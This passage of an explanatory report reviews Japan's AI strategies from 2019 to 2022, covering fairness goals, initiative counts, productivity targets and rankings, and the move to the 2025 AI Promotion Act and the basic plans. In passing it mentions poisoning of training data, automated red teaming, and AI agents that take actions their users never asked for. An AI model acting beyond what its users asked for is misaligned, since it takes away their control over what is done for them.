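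Nobody could have met this goal in full, because different ideas of fairness can conflict. For example, a bank might score loan applicants from two groups, one of which repays less often. It may want a given score to mean the same chance of repayment in both groups. It may also want to wrongly reject the same share of good borrowers, and wrongly accept the same share of bad ones, in each group. The bank cannot do both unless it predicts perfectly. Better algorithms cannot settle which kind of fairness matters more, so somebody has to choose.

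A narrower goal, such as measuring and reducing bias in specific uses, would have been achievable. RIKEN was still working on something similar in September 2025, when the Japan AI Safety Institute listed RIKEN's project to develop and evaluate methods for fairer decision-making.

In 2021 the Council recognised that engineers alone could not answer some of these questions. By then, ethical problems had led several AI services to close or change. The ministers asked the core centres to start work on ethics with scholars from the humanities and social sciences, beginning with the use of brain data. This was a sensible place to begin because few kinds of data are more private, and NICT's researchers had already used data from human brains to help train AI. One of the 2019 goals was also to estimate what people perceive as they watch a video.

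### Responsible AI and cautious users

The 2022 panel preferred the broader term "Responsible AI", which covered explainable AI and federated learning as well as ethical design from the start and audits of systems in use. The panel also gave security more weight. It warned that attackers could corrupt a system by feeding it false training data, and that a city that relied on AI would have more to lose when something failed.

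The government also hoped that better AI would overcome people's reluctance to use it. The Cabinet Office had reported the view that Japanese users expect too much of AI. If that is right, the competitive argument for trustworthy AI is weaker, because Japanese companies could spend years perfecting products while foreign rivals sold good ones and improved them in use. The panel's other suggestion, that people should work alongside AI and correct its mistakes, would probably increase adoption more and cost less.

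But the panel's own draft contains good reasons for caution. According to the draft, people cannot check a decision when they do not know the grounds for it, and they may fear that a system is biased by race or gender or will mishandle their personal data.

### What the goals missed

The quality assurance goal only works if developers can say what a system is for. They can do this for a crack detector. But a general-purpose model can write software, discuss an illness and plan a holiday, and users keep finding new uses for it. Testers cannot list all these uses in advance, so they cannot define the range of uses for which they are supposed to check its quality.

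The ministers had some warning, as the 2021 strategy noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, had caused a stir by writing text that seemed human. Their main response in that field was to have NICT work on simultaneous interpretation for the 2025 World Expo. They set no research goals for models that state falsehoods fluently, produce disinformation cheaply or help criminals, and they did not plan for AI agents that take actions their users never asked for.

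AI Strategy 2019 did foresee some of today's problems. It planned research on how to protect AI systems from attack, with results expected in five to ten years. It also called for university students and working adults to learn enough critical thinking not to accept whatever an AI system told them. By September 2025, Japanese researchers were working on several of the subjects missing from the strategies. The National Institute of Informatics had projects on false information in social media and on automated "red teaming", in which software tries to provoke a model into harmful answers over several turns of conversation.

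## How was progress measured, and what replaced the strategies?

The government measured progress by counting how many initiatives were on schedule. The share was 87 per cent for those due in fiscal 2019 and 90 per cent for those due in fiscal 2020. This measure did not show whether the initiatives achieved their aims. After 2022 the government stopped writing AI strategies of this kind. It now has a basic plan under a 2025 law and expects to revise the plan about once a year.

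### Counting initiatives

In each yearly follow-up, the ministries briefly reported on every initiative and, for those due by the end of the fiscal year, recorded whether the work had gone to plan. The expert meeting combined the results with a written verdict on each goal. Its first review, the follow-up of June 2020, covered 221 initiatives, 89 of which were due. The ministries had made some progress on 218 of the 221.

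The Cabinet Office published these results for the first two years:

| Field | On schedule, fiscal 2019 | On schedule, fiscal 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 27 of 31 (87%) | 58 of 63 (92%) |
| Research | 11 of 16 (69%) | 33 of 35 (94%) |
| Use in industry and society | 24 of 26 (92%) | 43 of 44 (98%) |
| Data infrastructure | 8 of 9 (89%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Digital government and small business support | 3 of 3 (100%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
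| Ethics and other | 4 of 4 (100%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Total | 77 of 89 (87%) | 154 of 171 (90%) |

Research improved most. Digital government and small business support did worst in the second year, although the fall from 100 to 60 per cent comes from just four unfinished initiatives.

Every initiative counts as one, so a checklist for pupils who take school computers home is worth as much as a new computing system for researchers. Many initiatives also asked for very little. One, due in fiscal 2020, was meant to get employers to consider certified university courses when they hired graduates, perhaps through a space on the application form. According to the annex to AI Strategy 2021, the ministries took several steps:

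- They explained the certification system to a committee of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.
- They interviewed companies about a planned website for employers who supported the system.
- They agreed to consider changes to the standard application form for high school leavers at some later date.

The ministries marked this initiative as on schedule, although nothing in their account shows that a single employer had changed how it hired.

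The ministries were sometimes stricter. Under another initiative, every high school that wanted remote teaching was to start using it. They published a guidebook and set aside money for cameras and microphones, but marked the work as partly unfinished and moved the deadline back a year. A guidebook was enough to complete a different initiative, on advanced technology in schools, because it required only guidelines. A ministry's score therefore depended partly on how ambitiously the task was worded.

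The follow-ups contain some better measures. By the first review, 35 per cent of the infrastructure managers overseen by the transport ministry had adopted new technology, including AI, for inspections, against a target of 20 per cent by fiscal 2020. This is evidence that inspection practices changed, although "new technology" covers more than AI.

The written assessments were also less favorable than the percentages. In education, 27 of the 31 initiatives due in the first year were on schedule, but the same review concluded that most measures meant for all students or all citizens had probably been too small.

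The scores may be high partly because ministries listed work they had already planned and funded, most of which they would have finished without a national strategy. In February 2022, at the last meeting of the panel preparing the new strategy, a participant said the ministries seemed to be steering their existing work towards it. According to the minutes, the participant thought the result would have more force if the ministries started from the strategic goals.

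In its April 2022 overview, the government repeated its 2021 admission that people could not yet fully feel the strategy's effects, and added that many initiatives were still under way. It gave the fiscal 2020 count again, but no count for fiscal 2021, which had just ended. In an early draft of the 2022 strategy, officials claimed that the plans for schools and company training were beginning to succeed. But they also said the effects were still hard to feel in skills, industrial competitiveness, an inclusive society and research, which made up most of the strategy's aims.

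### The productivity yardstick

Labour productivity was the one economic measure in the 2019 strategy. The ministers thought it had to grow by just over 6 per cent a year in nominal terms, which would raise it from $47.5 an hour in 2017 to about $85 after ten years. The American level in 2017 was $72, so the ministers must have allowed for growth abroad, of roughly 1.7 per cent a year in the American case. Japan would need growth of about 4.2 per cent a year to catch up if American productivity stood still, and about 7.4 per cent if it grew by 3 per cent a year. Nominal figures include price rises, so inflation abroad also moves the target.

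Japan had not begun to catch up by the 2022 draft, but it was far too early to expect that, because a student who took one of the first certified courses in 2021 would barely have started work.

Later figures could not show whether the strategy had raised output per hour either. The pandemic, prices, investment and the shrinking workforce also affect output per hour, and there is no Japan without an AI strategy to compare against. The ministers admitted part of this in the 2019 text, writing that the goal would also depend on other policies.

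More recent official estimates suggest that AI could supply only a small part of 6 per cent, so the 2019 yardstick looks like a poor test of an AI policy. Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 put the combined gain in labour productivity from robots, self-driving vehicles and AI at an average of 1.3 per cent a year. The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) cites a projection that faster adoption of AI will add 0.2 percentage points to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and capital do not explain. Total factor productivity is a narrower measure than output per hour because it leaves out the effect of buying more machines.

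### Outside assessments and rankings

An OECD entry last updated in July 2024 lists the strategy as not evaluated. But it includes periodic monitoring among the strategy's methods, which fairly describes the yearly count.

International rankings assess Japan as a whole, not the strategy, and the results are mostly poor. A project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party collected several results in a draft of its *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), a white paper on AI. The Swiss business school IMD ranked Japan 29th of 63 countries for digital competitiveness in 2022, and last on some measures, including the use of data. About 21 per cent of Japanese companies had adopted AI, against 44 per cent of American ones. At CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision, Japanese authors accounted for 1.5 per cent of papers in 2022, against 45 per cent for Chinese authors and 21 per cent for American ones. But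 the team thought Japanese companies had competitive products in face and object recognition, so a count of papers may understate what the country can do.

The July 2026 slides compare generative AI use in Japan with use in Germany, the United States and China. In the communications ministry's survey for 2024, 26.7 per cent of people in Japan had used it, up from 9.1 per cent a year earlier. The figure was 59.2 per cent in Germany, 68.8 per cent in the United States and 81.2 per cent in China. About 55 per cent of Japanese companies used it in their work, compared with over 90 per cent in each of the other three countries.

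Microsoft's estimates for early 2026 put usage in Japan at 22.5 per cent of the population, 48th in the world, although it had grown faster than in all but two countries. The United States was at 31.3 per cent. China, the leader in the ministry's survey, came 59th with 16.4 per cent. The two sources measure different things and neither deserves much weight on its own, but both put Japan behind the United States.

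The ministry also asked Japanese people why they did not use generative AI. About 40 per cent said they had no need for it, and 39 per cent said they did not know how to use it. Literacy courses should help the second group, but most adults left education before the courses existed.

The government's judgement has become harsher. *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (Jiji Press, 2025) reports the plan's warning that Japan trails even some smaller economies in developing AI, and that the gap is widening every year. In the second plan, ministers wrote that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind growing countries in both AI use and private investment. After six years, the government did not claim to be close to the 2019 strategy's second objective, which was to lead the world in applying AI to real-world industry. This does not prove that the strategy failed, since Japan might have done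 worse without it.

### From ChatGPT to a new law

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, seven months after the Council adopted its last AI strategy. The ruling party formed its project team in February 2023 and held seven hearings. Hiroaki Kitano, who had chaired the 2022 panel, told the team that something comparable to the invention of the combustion engine, the semiconductor or the internet was happening at explosive speed.

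The team called for a new national strategy and someone to lead it. The team credited the yearly updates with driving policy and monitoring, and noted that the government planned no "AI Strategy 2023". Officials intended to cover AI in one chapter of the general innovation strategy instead.

Most of the experts the team consulted doubted that Japan could soon build a competitive large model on its own. The team therefore recommended starting with foreign models while developing Japanese skills. It also wanted more computing power, better Japanese data and quick trials in ministries, such as drafting answers to parliamentary questions. It kept the training programmes of AI Strategy 2022.

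The larger change was in regulation. The government had relied on voluntary guidelines since 2019. The team warned that Japan's AI market could become isolated if the country's rules differed too much from those abroad, and asked the government to consider legislation on serious human rights violations, national security and interference in democracy.

In 2023 the government created the AI Strategy Council, a separate body from the Council that had adopted the three strategies. At the new council's seventh meeting, in December 2023, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of what became the Japan AI Safety Institute. The institute opened in February 2024 to develop ways of testing AI systems, and has published guides to safety evaluation and red teaming. RIKEN, NICT and AIST, the institutes behind the AI core centres, work with it. The government now plans to roughly double the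 safety institute's staff, using the British institute as a benchmark.

General AI policy stayed in the innovation strategy for the time being. In the 2024 edition, the government promised computing power for a wide range of developers and more high-quality Japanese data. It also noted the risks of false information and more sophisticated crime.

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Act created the AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the whole cabinet and is led by the Prime Minister, and requires a basic plan for AI. The government can investigate cases where AI harms people's rights and give companies guidance and advice, and companies must cooperate with its policies. These provisions are fairly mild, and closer to the voluntary approach of 2019 than the party's warning might suggest.

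### The basic plans

The cabinet adopted the first basic plan on 23 December 2025. Four days earlier, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had asked for a fuller version by the summer, with investment targets, reforms of the rules, and measures on training and data, according to an April 2026 Cabinet Office paper. Working groups met from February, and the cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July 2026.

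The public had little time to comment on the draft, even though the plan depends on companies changing how they work. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained in June 2026 that the government had allowed less than a week. It asked for about a month and said it had made a similar complaint about the guidelines issued under the Act.

The second plan centres on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It favours "vertical AI", built for one industry such as shipbuilding or finance, and "physical AI", which operates robots and vehicles. The terms are new, but the reasoning is much the same as the 2019 strategy's case for focusing on real-world industry.

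| | AI Strategy 2019 | Second AI Basic Plan (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted by | The Council, under the Chief Cabinet Secretary | The cabinet |
| AI skills for everyone | Yearly numbers for schools, universities and adults | Basic AI literacy for all citizens, with no numbers |
| Initiatives | Responsible ministries and usually a deadline | Responsible ministries, usually with one in the lead, but no deadline |
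| Measure of progress | Share of due initiatives on schedule | Benchmarks still to be chosen |
| Revision | In 2021 and 2022 | Every year, in principle |

Naming a lead ministry is an improvement, because one ministry now has to answer for work that several share. Dropping the deadlines is a step back, since nobody can repeat even the crude count of 2020 and 2021 without them. The ministers promised "appropriate benchmarks" in the plan but did not name any. These could more than make up for the lost deadlines if they measure results, such as how many small firms use AI and what they gain from it.

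The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI are still in use as the basis of the plan's first principle, which is to promote innovation while reducing risks. The ministers intend to examine what form the Social Principles should take now that AI agents can act for people. The Council still coordinates science and innovation policy, but the Prime Minister's headquarters now runs AI policy. A panel of 16 people from business, universities and elsewhere advises the headquarters, whereas three experts drafted the whole of the earlier strategy.

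The clearest advance is in the government's own use of AI. In 2022 most ministries had not started using it. By July 2026 the government was providing a generative AI system called GENAI to 180,000 of its employees. That figure measures access rather than useful work, and counts of student places have a similar limit.

The 2019 education targets were due in March 2026. The second basic plan, adopted less than four months later, does not review them or mention the strategy that set them.
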